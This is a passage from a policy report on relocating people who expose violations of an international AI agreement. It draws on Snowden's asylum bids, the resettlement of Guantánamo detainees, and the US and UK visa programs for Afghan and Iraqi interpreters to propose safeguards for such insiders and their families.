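| Refused in effect, without ruling on the claim | Brazil, China |
| Gave no answer | Cuba |

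The United States had made clear to several countries that taking Edward Snowden would have consequences, according to the Daily Maverick's *Snowden’s options narrow as asylum requests spurned*. Its allies refused him, said he could apply only from their territory, or did both. DW's *Asylum trouble for Snowden* (2013) reported that Germany, Poland and India also said he had to apply on their soil.

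Austria, Finland, Ireland and Switzerland, neutral states that belonged to no military alliance, also answered that applicants had to be on their territory. As Williams pointed out, this let them avoid a decision. A neutral government often wants to mediate between rivals or trade with both, and accepting an insider threatens that. A body that wants neutral hosts should get their consent before anyone needs it and bring the insider to the border with a visa, so that hosts can't refuse because the insider is elsewhere.

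China and Russia were more cautious about accepting Snowden than one might expect. China let him leave Hong Kong for Moscow, so it did not have to decide whether to shelter him. Although Russia was on poor terms with Washington, President Putin said Snowden could stay only if he stopped releasing secrets that harmed the United States. Snowden withdrew his asylum request, then renewed it after nearly three weeks in the airport. Russia later gave him citizenship.

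The firmest offers of asylum to Edward Snowden came from Latin American governments that were already hostile to the United States. Bolivia's president made his offer after France and Portugal closed their airspace to his plane, suspecting that Snowden was on board. An offer made in anger may not last, and it would make an AI insider look like a political trophy. An offer also has to include transport, which Snowden did not get from Venezuela's president, who visited Moscow while he was there.

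An American AI insider could expect answers similar to those Snowden received. The insider would be in a better position in one way, because they would be reporting to an organisation the United States had joined, while Snowden gave secrets to journalists. A Chinese insider would have more choice, because the United States and many of its allies might accept one. China would still press every government the insider approached to refuse.

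### Paying other states: the Guantánamo detainees

The United States has had to persuade other countries to accept people. By 2009 it had cleared many men for release from its military prison in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, but couldn't send them home because they might be tortured there or their country was too unstable. Congress then barred their transfer to the United States.

Rietveld, van Wijk and Bolhuis (2021), in *Who wants 'the worst of the worst'*, traced 150 Guantanamo detainees whom the United States resettled in 29 countries between 2006 and 2017. Full democracies took 13 percent of them and authoritarian states took 52 percent. Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia together took 45 percent. NATO allies took 23 percent, but Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom took none.

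A few governments acted on principle. Portugal's political elite included people the country's former dictatorship had tortured, and Uruguay's president, José Mujica, had been a political prisoner. An American official confirmed that Uruguay's offer involved no money. But these states took few people, with Uruguay accepting six.

Others bargained for something in return. In leaked diplomatic cables, an American envoy told the Maldives that other states had received $25,000 to $85,000 per detainee for living costs. Bulgaria hoped for visa-free travel to the United States. The United States offered Kiribati, a Pacific island state, $3 million in aid to take 17 Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority in China, or about $176,000 each. It reportedly offered Palau up to $200 million in aid for the same men, which would fund the AI relocation program costed earlier for more than 12 years.

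The Uighurs held at Guantánamo are the best comparison for insiders from a great power, because China wanted them back. Only countries that China couldn't intimidate would help, according to *End 24 Years Of Injustice* by the campaign group Close Guantánamo. Albania took five in 2006. The other 17 went to Bermuda, Palau, Switzerland, El Salvador and Slovakia, and the last of them left Guantánamo only at the end of 2013. At the time, Palau and El Salvador recognised Taiwan, so they had no diplomatic relations with Beijing to lose. A verification body could look for hosts that are similarly independent of an insider's home state, but only about a dozen states still recognise Taiwan, and most are very small.

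The terms of these deals stayed secret, but officials said hosts would provide housing, living stipends and language classes if necessary, according to Worthington (2018). The NZ Herald reported that Qatar housed five senior Taliban members with their families and let them move freely around Doha, but that they needed permission from both Qatar and the United States to travel abroad.

Results varied widely. The World's *What happened after Guantanamo for these ex-detainees* (2016) reports that the men's warm reception in Uruguay didn't last. According to The Intercept (2023), a UN special rapporteur found that former detainees in Kazakhstan were effectively under house arrest and that those in the United Arab Emirates had gone to another form of prison. The Trump administration had by then closed the State Department office that negotiated the transfers and monitored the men afterwards, so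 nobody in Washington was clearly responsible for making the host countries keep their promises.

Insiders should be easier to place than the Guantánamo detainees, whom American officials had called the worst of the worst, but a verification body can't offer host states visa-free travel or support for a loan from the International Monetary Fund. It could ask wealthy members to offer such favours on its behalf, but the host would then owe its cooperation to those members. An authoritarian host is especially dangerous for an insider because it can later trade the family's safety for favours from the home state without answering to a court or parliament. The body should pay small democracies generously to take insiders rather than accept free places from an authoritarian government.

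### When protection looks like recruitment

Vanunu was a technician, and Norway had no use for what he knew about reactors. An AI researcher may know training methods that companies in the receiving state would pay millions for. The home state could then describe any relocation as a theft of talent, sometimes correctly.

Few people have the most valuable knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. If a program moved 20 households a year, including two such people, it would relocate about 7 percent of those 150 in five years. The home state would judge the program by those few, even though most insiders would be far less valuable.

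Governments have recruited a rival's scientists before. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers in a secret program known as Project Overcast and later as Operation Paperclip. The draft agreement's commentary cites the program as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. A home state might cite the same program to support its fear that a rival will recruit its scientists.

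The draft agreement also gives states reasons to restrict where researchers go. Article VIII forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft, warns that a country outside the agreement could gain a disproportionate advantage if even a few researchers moved there. The team wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries, and says people who go there to do banned work should risk arrest.

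The asylum clause doesn't contradict these rules outright, because a state that takes in a researcher isn't assisting banned research unless the researcher resumes it. But the researcher's home country could use the rules on talent to justify exit controls like those China already imposes, and border guards can't tell an engineer who plans to report a violation from one who plans to join a foreign project.

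Relocation could also conflict with monitoring. Article IX suggests tracking the jobs of people who used to work on restricted research, and reports would go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would both sit. The home state might be able to see where a relocated researcher worked if they stayed on the register, but other members might suspect a secret project if the researcher disappeared from it. The protection unit could instead certify under a code number that the person was doing permitted work, and an official from an uninvolved state could check a sample of these certificates without copying any addresses.

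### Ways to reassure the home state

One remedy is to settle insiders only in states without frontier AI projects. This would exclude the two governments with the most to gain from a rival's engineers, and make it harder to portray the program as recruitment. It would also exclude some of the states best able to protect an insider's family. The host state should still be a party to the agreement, because otherwise an engineer could help it start a project that inspectors would not see.

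Location alone wouldn't prevent recruitment, though, because a researcher in Montevideo can work for a laboratory in California over the internet. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also cites an estimate that many algorithmic innovations take fewer than eight chips to develop, and the agreement would let anyone own that many. Any rule about where insiders live would therefore need to come with limits on their work.

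The body could bar relocated researchers from AI work and compensate them. The agreement would already ban restricted research for everyone, so the bar would affect only permitted AI work, such as medical applications. A permanent bar would be harsh, because colleagues who had kept quiet at home could still do that work. Three years might be enough for many technical secrets to lose most of their value. Technicians and suppliers who know no valuable methods shouldn't face any bar.

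Suppose five of the 20 new households each year include a researcher who accepts the bar, and the body pays each of these researchers $300,000 a year for three years on top of ordinary support. It would be paying 15 researchers at a time, which would add $4.5 million a year to the program's cost, raising it from $16 million to $20.5 million. Members might object to paying one family so much more than another, but without the payment a researcher would have a strong reason to work in secret.

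The body could also find these researchers other jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994, employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members of the agreement fund safer research posts for former AI developers, partly to make the developers more expensive for a hostile state to hire. A relocated insider could take one of these posts without standing out, since many other former developers would hold them too.

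Another remedy is to limit what insiders may disclose, as with the narrower immunity suggested earlier. They could describe the violation but would not share model weights or training methods, and the receiving state would promise not to ask about these. Its security service would dislike this, because technical questions help to expose a planted informant. The body's analysts could ask those questions instead and tell the service only whether they think the insider is genuine.

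No one could verify that an insider was keeping a promise of silence. An engineer might describe a training method to a neighbour, and the home state would find out only if a rival's models suddenly improved. Putin's condition for Snowden suggests another problem, that a receiving state might extend the limits to everything the insider says in public to protect its own relations with the home state. The insider could not then reply if the home state called them a liar. The limits should therefore cover only a list of specific technical secrets, leaving the insider free to talk about the violation.

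Barring insiders from AI work, with pay, seems the most useful of these remedies because an inspector can check a person's job much more easily than their conversations. It still wouldn't satisfy a government that simply wanted its engineer back.

### What the United States and China would have to accept

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly how it would treat an AI insider whom a third country protected. Their recent policies suggest they are competing for each other's experts. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to contact it. That October China introduced a visa to attract young foreign scientists and engineers, and in 2026 it tightened controls on researchers who want to leave.

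Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, so neither has accepted even its members' limited duty to help protect witnesses. An AI agreement could borrow the Court's wording without mentioning the Court, whose name would be a liability in Washington. Both countries have joined the UN conventions against corruption and organised crime. The language on relocation in those conventions would be more familiar to their negotiators, but it is much weaker than the Court's.

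The United States and China might agree that neither will take the other's insiders through the program. The insiders would go to third states under the same ban on AI work, and neither power would demand their extradition or punish the host.

If an American with a security clearance revealed a secret American data center to an organisation that China helps run, the United States would have to tolerate that person living freely in a country such as Uruguay. Its treatment of Snowden suggests that it would find this very hard. China would have to let its engineers' relatives leave, and it would have to stop pressing small countries to return people, as it pressed them to return Uighurs.

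A ban on the United States and China taking each other's insiders would favour China, because more Chinese engineers would probably choose to move to the United States than the reverse. A duty to let families leave would favour the United States, which doesn't normally stop them. The United States could accept the ban in exchange for China accepting the duty, so the two rules are easier to agree on together than separately.

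Neither the CIA nor China's intelligence services would agree to turn away every engineer from the other country who contacted them. The rule could apply only to people who come through the verification body. It would then leave ordinary espionage unrestricted, as arms control treaties generally do. But an insider could then compare offers. An engineer who wanted to keep working on frontier AI would do better with the CIA than with a third state and a three-year bar, so the body might lose the insiders with the most to tell.

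Both powers would also want a say in which states could be hosts. They could start with a list of forty states, and each power could strike out ten, which would leave at least twenty. The list would be public, but the body could keep secret which of those states had signed relocation agreements.

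## Whether states keep relocation promises: visas for Afghan and Iraqi interpreters

A state can promise to take people in and later change its mind, as Niger did with the eight Rwandans. The United States has made a similar promise on a much larger scale. Since 2006 it has offered Special Immigrant Visas to Iraqis and Afghans who risked their lives by working for it during its wars. It has issued about 180,000, counting family members, but most applicants waited much longer than Congress intended, and in January 2026 the government almost completely stopped issuing the visas to Afghans.

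### Who qualifies and what they must prove

Congress created three visa programs for Iraqis and Afghans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi and Afghan Special Immigrant Visa Programs* (2025). The oldest is for translators and interpreters and normally admits only 50 a year, not counting their families. The other two are for people who worked for the US government or its contractors for at least a year. The Iraqi program stopped taking applications in September 2014, and the Afghan one stopped on 31 December 2025.

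Applicants to the two larger programs must show "faithful and valuable service" and a serious threat because of their work. They can bring a spouse and unmarried children under 21, but not parents or siblings. The applicant, spouse and children all get permanent residence on arrival.

The table shows the stages for an Afghan applicant. The times are averages for January to March 2026, from the State Department's *Posting of the Afghan Special Immigrant Visa (SIV) Quarterly Report*.

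| Stage | What happens | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of employment | The applicant sends a letter from the employer, a recommendation from an American supervisor and a statement about the threat. Officials check that nothing is missing | 9 |
| Mission approval | Officials acting for the US ambassador decide whether the applicant qualifies | 506 |
| Petition | Since July 2022, new applicants have made this formal request on the mission form | No separate wait |
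| Visa application | The family sends passports, birth certificates and other papers | 9 |
| Interview | The family waits for an appointment at a US embassy outside Afghanistan | 190 |
| Security checks | Other officials review the case if the interviewing officer asks them to | 111 |
| Travel | The family flies to the United States | Not counted |

These steps add up to 825 days, but the department reported a total of 931 and did not explain the difference. In 2013, Congress directed that the government should finish all steps under its control within nine months of a complete application, with an exception for high-risk cases. The reported total is more than three times as long.

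The average is also hard to interpret. It includes the time applicants spend trying to reach a country with a US embassy, because the one in Kabul closed in August 2021. It leaves out the time they spend collecting documents. The State Department's inspector general called the method for measuring waits "inconsistent and potentially flawed" in 2020. Two years later the inspector general could not calculate an overall time, partly because the agencies' computer systems didn't work together.

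### Missing records and open-ended checks

Most Afghan applicants worked for contractors, and the US government kept no central record of who they were. *The Unfinished Mission* (VanDiver, 2026) describes employers that had closed, kept poor records or refused to help. VanDiver runs AfghanEvac, a group that campaigns for these applicants, but takes most of the figures from government records.

Officials also rechecked letters they had already accepted. In one case a supervisor could not confirm his letter again because the Taliban had kidnapped him. Some applicants lost their approval because nobody could reach the person who had recommended them.

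Security checks also caused delays. The State Department said in 2021 that processing after the interview could take from less than 30 days to more than a year. In March 2020 the office that coordinated the checks had one analyst for this work. The nine-month rule exempted high-risk cases, so the people with the most complicated histories had no firm deadline.

An AI insider would have even more trouble than an interpreter getting a letter from an employer, since asking for one could reveal the plan to leave. The verification body should certify the insider's work instead of the employer. The receiving state should not be able to withdraw its approval later just because a former colleague has stopped responding.

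### Visas by year

The figures up to 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service and include people who received permanent residence while already in the United States. The later figures count only visas issued abroad. Neither set of figures includes the small translator program. US fiscal years start in October.

| Fiscal year | Iraqis, with family | Afghans, with family | Afghan applicants only |
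|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,765 | 628 | 262 |
| 2010 | 1,991 | 43 | 7 |
| 2011 | 669 | 31 | 3 |
| 2012 | 3,870 | 125 | 63 |
| 2013 | 3,555 | 1,498 | 652 |
| 2014 | 1,510 | 9,107 | 3,441 |
| 2015 | 1,180 | 6,712 | 2,301 |
| 2016 | 2,250 | 12,086 | 3,626 |
| 2017 | 2,134 | 16,170 | 4,120 |
| 2018 | 524 | 7,234 | 1,649 |
| 2019 | 248 | 9,741 | 2,347 |
| 2020 | 98 | 7,823 | 1,799 |
| 2021 | 58 | 10,093 | 2,212 |
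| 2022 | 241 | 11,502 | 2,694 |
| 2023 | 224 | 26,768 | 6,660 |
| 2024 | – | 33,119 | – |
| 2025 | – | 18,319 | 4,391 |
| October–December 2025 | – | 2,036 | 468 |
| January–March 2026 | – | 3 | 1 |

In the early years, the caps did little to limit the number of visas issued. Congress allowed 1,500 Afghan applicants a year from 2009 to 2013, or 7,500 in all, but fewer than 1,000 received visas. The Iraqi program used about 6,000 of its first 25,000 places, and the rest expired.

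The number of Afghan visas issued rose sixfold in the fiscal year when Congress adopted the nine-month deadline. The deadline probably helped even though the government didn't meet it, but Congress also made more visas available that year and the State Department reorganised its work.

The cap on visas matters more now. Congress has authorised 50,500 visas for Afghan applicants since December 2014, and 5,978 remained at the end of March 2026. The State Department's *An Update to the Status of the Afghan Special Immigrant Visa Program* (2026) reports that two months earlier, 23,431 applicants with mission approval were waiting for the later stages. The remaining visas would cover about a quarter of them. Reason's *Special Immigrant Visa Program Needs Resuscitation, but It's Not Dead Yet* (2026) reported that the spending law Congress passed in February 2026 added no visas.

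Another 66,126 applicants were waiting for a mission decision at the end of March, and 62,043 had sent only some of their documents. The responsible office made 44,380 decisions in fiscal 2025, and at that rate it would clear the 66,126 in about 18 months. It made only 2,301 in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would need about seven years.

The office also turned down or revoked approval for 2,097 applicants that quarter, about nine-tenths of its decisions. In 2023, a State Department spokesperson said that about half of complete applications historically failed at this stage. The office was working mostly on its two lowest priority groups in early 2026, which may explain part of the increase. The usual reasons for refusal include missing documents, so some of these applicants may have done the work.

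### Applicants killed while waiting

The State Department's quarterly reports do not count applicants who died while waiting. In 2021 the veterans' group No One Left Behind estimated that at least 300 interpreters or their relatives had been killed since 2014. An estimate like this misses people whose families didn't contact anyone. It also doesn't show how many of the dead had applied for a visa or whether a faster decision would have saved them.

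Congress has indirectly acknowledged the danger that applicants will die while waiting. Since 2021, a widow, widower or child can continue a case if the applicant died after applying for mission approval. Previously, they could do so only if the applicant had reached a later stage.

Mohammed Karaghool served alongside US special forces in Iraq as a translator. He recounts in *We both swore the same oath. Afghan allies are still waiting* (Marcellus and Karaghool, 2026) that an Iraqi judge gave his name to militias in 2012. Officers aligned with the militias kidnapped him the next year, and he remained a prisoner until 2016. His visa took two and a half years.

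A verification body could count deaths more accurately because it would know every household it had agreed to help. The count should also include people it rejected, if it can safely learn what happened to them. Otherwise it could improve its record by turning away the people in the most danger.

### What suing over the delays achieved

Five applicants sued the government in 2018 on behalf of everyone whose case was late. Federal judge Tanya Chutkan ruled in 2019 that the delays were unreasonable. In 2020 she approved a plan with a deadline for each step, including 120 days for mission approval, and required regular progress reports. According to VanDiver, the plan covered about 10,000 stalled applications, and by mid-2021 the government was meeting most of its deadlines.

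After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, applications surged and the government asked the judge to end the plan. She refused but agreed to adjust it. In September 2025 the government reported that nearly 15,000 people covered by the case had been waiting an average of 663 days for Chief of Mission approval. It had also cut the staff of the unit responsible by 30 percent, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Afghan and Iraqi Allies v. Rubio*.

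In late 2025 the government suspended these decisions indefinitely. It resumed a few in late January 2026. On 6 February Chutkan ruled that the suspension was unlawful because the exception for security risks applied to individual cases, not to a whole nationality. She later ordered the government to make a certain number of decisions each month, and it made 916 in June, according to IRAP (2026), the legal aid group that brought the case.

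The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to make the government issue visas, and her order didn't decide whether it must. From early March to early June, the government issued one visa to a person covered by the case, according to VanDiver. The average wait for mission approval rose to 698 days. The case covers only people who had applied by late February 2022, so later applicants have no court-ordered deadlines.

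An AI insider could win a similar case and still be stuck in their home country. A useful deadline would therefore cover admission to the host country as well as the decision on whether the insider qualifies.

### How the promise stopped in 2026

In January 2025 the Trump administration paused the flights that took applicants from Kabul to countries where they could attend interviews. That June, the president suspended entry for most Afghans but exempted people with these visas. In November an Afghan man shot two National Guard members in Washington, killing one of them. The president then ended the exemption, effective 1 January 2026.

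The government still interviewed some applicants but then refused them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration strikes another hammer blow at Afghan allies* (2026) reported that VanDiver knew of more than a dozen such cases by early January. From January to March, 1,849 Afghans, including family members, had interviews, and the State Department issued three visas. The Lead Inspector General (2026) found that no Afghan applicant had received an exception to the ban. The three visas probably went to people with passports from other countries, because the State Department had issued none to applicants using Afghan passports.

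The ban's supporters argue that the program had become too broad and its vetting too weak. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Capitol Hill Briefing Highlights Security Risks in Biden-Era Afghan Evacuation Program* describes a briefing at which Andrew Veprek, a State Department official, contrasted the program with older visas that required 15 years of service. VanDiver replies that a government review found only 55 Afghan evacuees who matched a terrorist watchlist, and that 46 of them were off the list by mid-2024. Watchlists can miss dangerous people, so this doesn't settle how good the vetting was. But stopping every visa also blocks people against whom the government has no evidence.

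In August 2026 a court struck down a separate pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries, but Afghans still faced delays (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghan Immigrants Still Face US Visa Delays After Court Ruling*). By mid-November the total for the year was still three visas, according to AfghanEvac's *The Afghan SIV Program* (2026). The group's guide says people who already held valid visas could still travel, but IRAP describes the ban as stopping most Afghans, including those with these visas.

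Afghans are living in Camp As Sayliyah, a former US base in Qatar, where they had expected to wait for flights to America. VanDiver counted 1,039 people there at the end of July, including 433 children. Nearly all had passed US vetting, but 292 could not move on because officials had flagged someone in their family. In February, wreckage from an intercepted Iranian missile hit one family's shelter.

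The State Department considered sending the camp's residents to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 30 September, a day before the camp was due to close, the administration agreed to keep it open for nine more months (Tubman 2026, *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve*; AfghanEvac). Only five residents had reached the United States since October 2025. Many more applicants are in Pakistan, which has been sending Afghans back to the Taliban.

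Even after settling in the United States, hundreds of people now worry that the government will revoke their permanent residence, according to NPR's *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan* (2026). VanDiver describes former applicants who have learned that the government has withdrawn approvals it gave years ago and may try to deport them.

### Britain's leaked list

Britain also offered to relocate Afghans who had worked with its forces, and so created a list of people the Taliban might want to find. The spreadsheet that leaked in 2022 exposed around 25,000 people, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25,000 afghans’ data* (2026). The earlier figure of nearly 19,000 probably counted only applicants, not the relatives they named.

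Parliament's defence committee called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" (Civil Service World, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*, 2026). The ministry had kept sensitive records in Excel files without considering that they might contain hidden data. The relocation unit reported 18 more breaches over the next 21 months, according to Afghan Paper (2026). By August 2026, the number of leaks involving these Afghans had reportedly reached 50 (Rahmati, *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*, 2026).

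After the government discovered the leak in August 2023, a court order stopped the press from reporting it until July 2025. Publicity might have led the Taliban to look for the list before Britain could move people. But secrecy kept many of the people listed from taking precautions and Parliament from checking whether the rescue was working. About 1,000 people have begun legal action.

Researchers have linked 49 deaths to the leak, according to Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026). The figure relies on affected Afghans' reports about relatives and colleagues, so it can't establish that the killers used the file. A 2025 review for the ministry concluded that being on the list was unlikely to be the sole reason for an attack, partly because the Taliban already had other records. Tech Times also reports that 24,000 eligible Afghans were still waiting for resettlement in June 2026.

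For a verification body, the most dangerous records would be those on insiders still in the home state, including any it has turned down. It could delete their names once a case closes and keep only a code to identify repeat applications. It also needs to agree with each insider in advance on how to warn them of a leak, because an unexpected phone call could expose them.

### What carries over to AI insiders

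A program for 20 households a year would relocate people faster than the American programs did, because it wouldn't have a queue of 66,000 people or have to evacuate a city during a military collapse, and its staff could know every case.

In other ways, an AI program would be harder to run. American veterans have campaigned for years for Afghans they served with, but relocated engineers would have no similar supporters, especially if their names were secret. China would also have far more power to punish a small receiving state than the Taliban have to punish the United States.

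Both programs would have the same difficulties with families. Visa rules may exclude a parent, and a security concern about one relative can delay everyone. The receiving state could admit the rest of the family while it investigates that person, but only if the family is willing to separate.

Like the interpreters, insiders would also depend on future governments to keep the promise. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a government takes office that won't keep it. An insider who waits 931 days for admission faces about a 12 percent risk that the promise will fail first. With a three-day wait, the risk is about 0.04 percent. Fast admission therefore protects insiders from changes of government as well as from their home state.

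If a relocated insider attacked someone, the receiving state might close the program to everyone, as it might after an election. The agreement should let the state suspend an individual on specific evidence, but not a whole nationality, and families it has already accepted should keep their places.

### How to test a promise before relying on it

An insider can't know whether a future government will keep a relocation promise, but can check how much of it the state has already carried out. The best evidence is a visa for every member of the household, issued before the insider discloses any identifying information. The insider could first give the verification body an anonymous outline of the violation. If the body judged it serious, the state would issue temporary visas, and only then would the insider name the site.

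Fabricators would gain little from this order as long as the visas were temporary. A visa in a passport could alert a border guard, so the state might store it electronically or leave it at a consulate in another country.

A valid visa doesn't guarantee entry to the United States, because the Department of Homeland Security makes the final decision at the border (testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). A receiving state's law should therefore require border officials to admit anyone with a relocation visa unless the officials have new evidence of a specific danger.

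The law also needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Under the American rule, officials "should" finish within nine months, and applicants had to sue to get enforceable dates. Under the 72-hour limit suggested earlier for AI insiders, a state that doesn't reply in time has to admit the family temporarily.

The body should set aside the money for relocation before the insider acts. In January 2025 a freeze on US foreign aid cut off travel funds even for Afghans who already had visas. The body could publish the size of its reserve beside the amount it has promised to families, so that insiders could see whether it has enough. But a sufficient reserve would not have helped the Afghans whom the United States later barred from entering.

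Finally, the body should publish the results of each promise. The State Department's quarterly reports are flawed, but they showed judges and campaigners that the program had stopped. The body should report how many households asked for help, how many arrived, how many it or a state refused, and how many later lost their status or came to harm. With so few cases, it may have to combine several years of figures.

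The body should also count people who are still waiting, because an insider deciding whether to report would want to know about them. Suppose nine households arrive in three days each and a tenth is still waiting after 700 days. The average for completed cases is three days, but the average wait so far for all ten is about 73 days.
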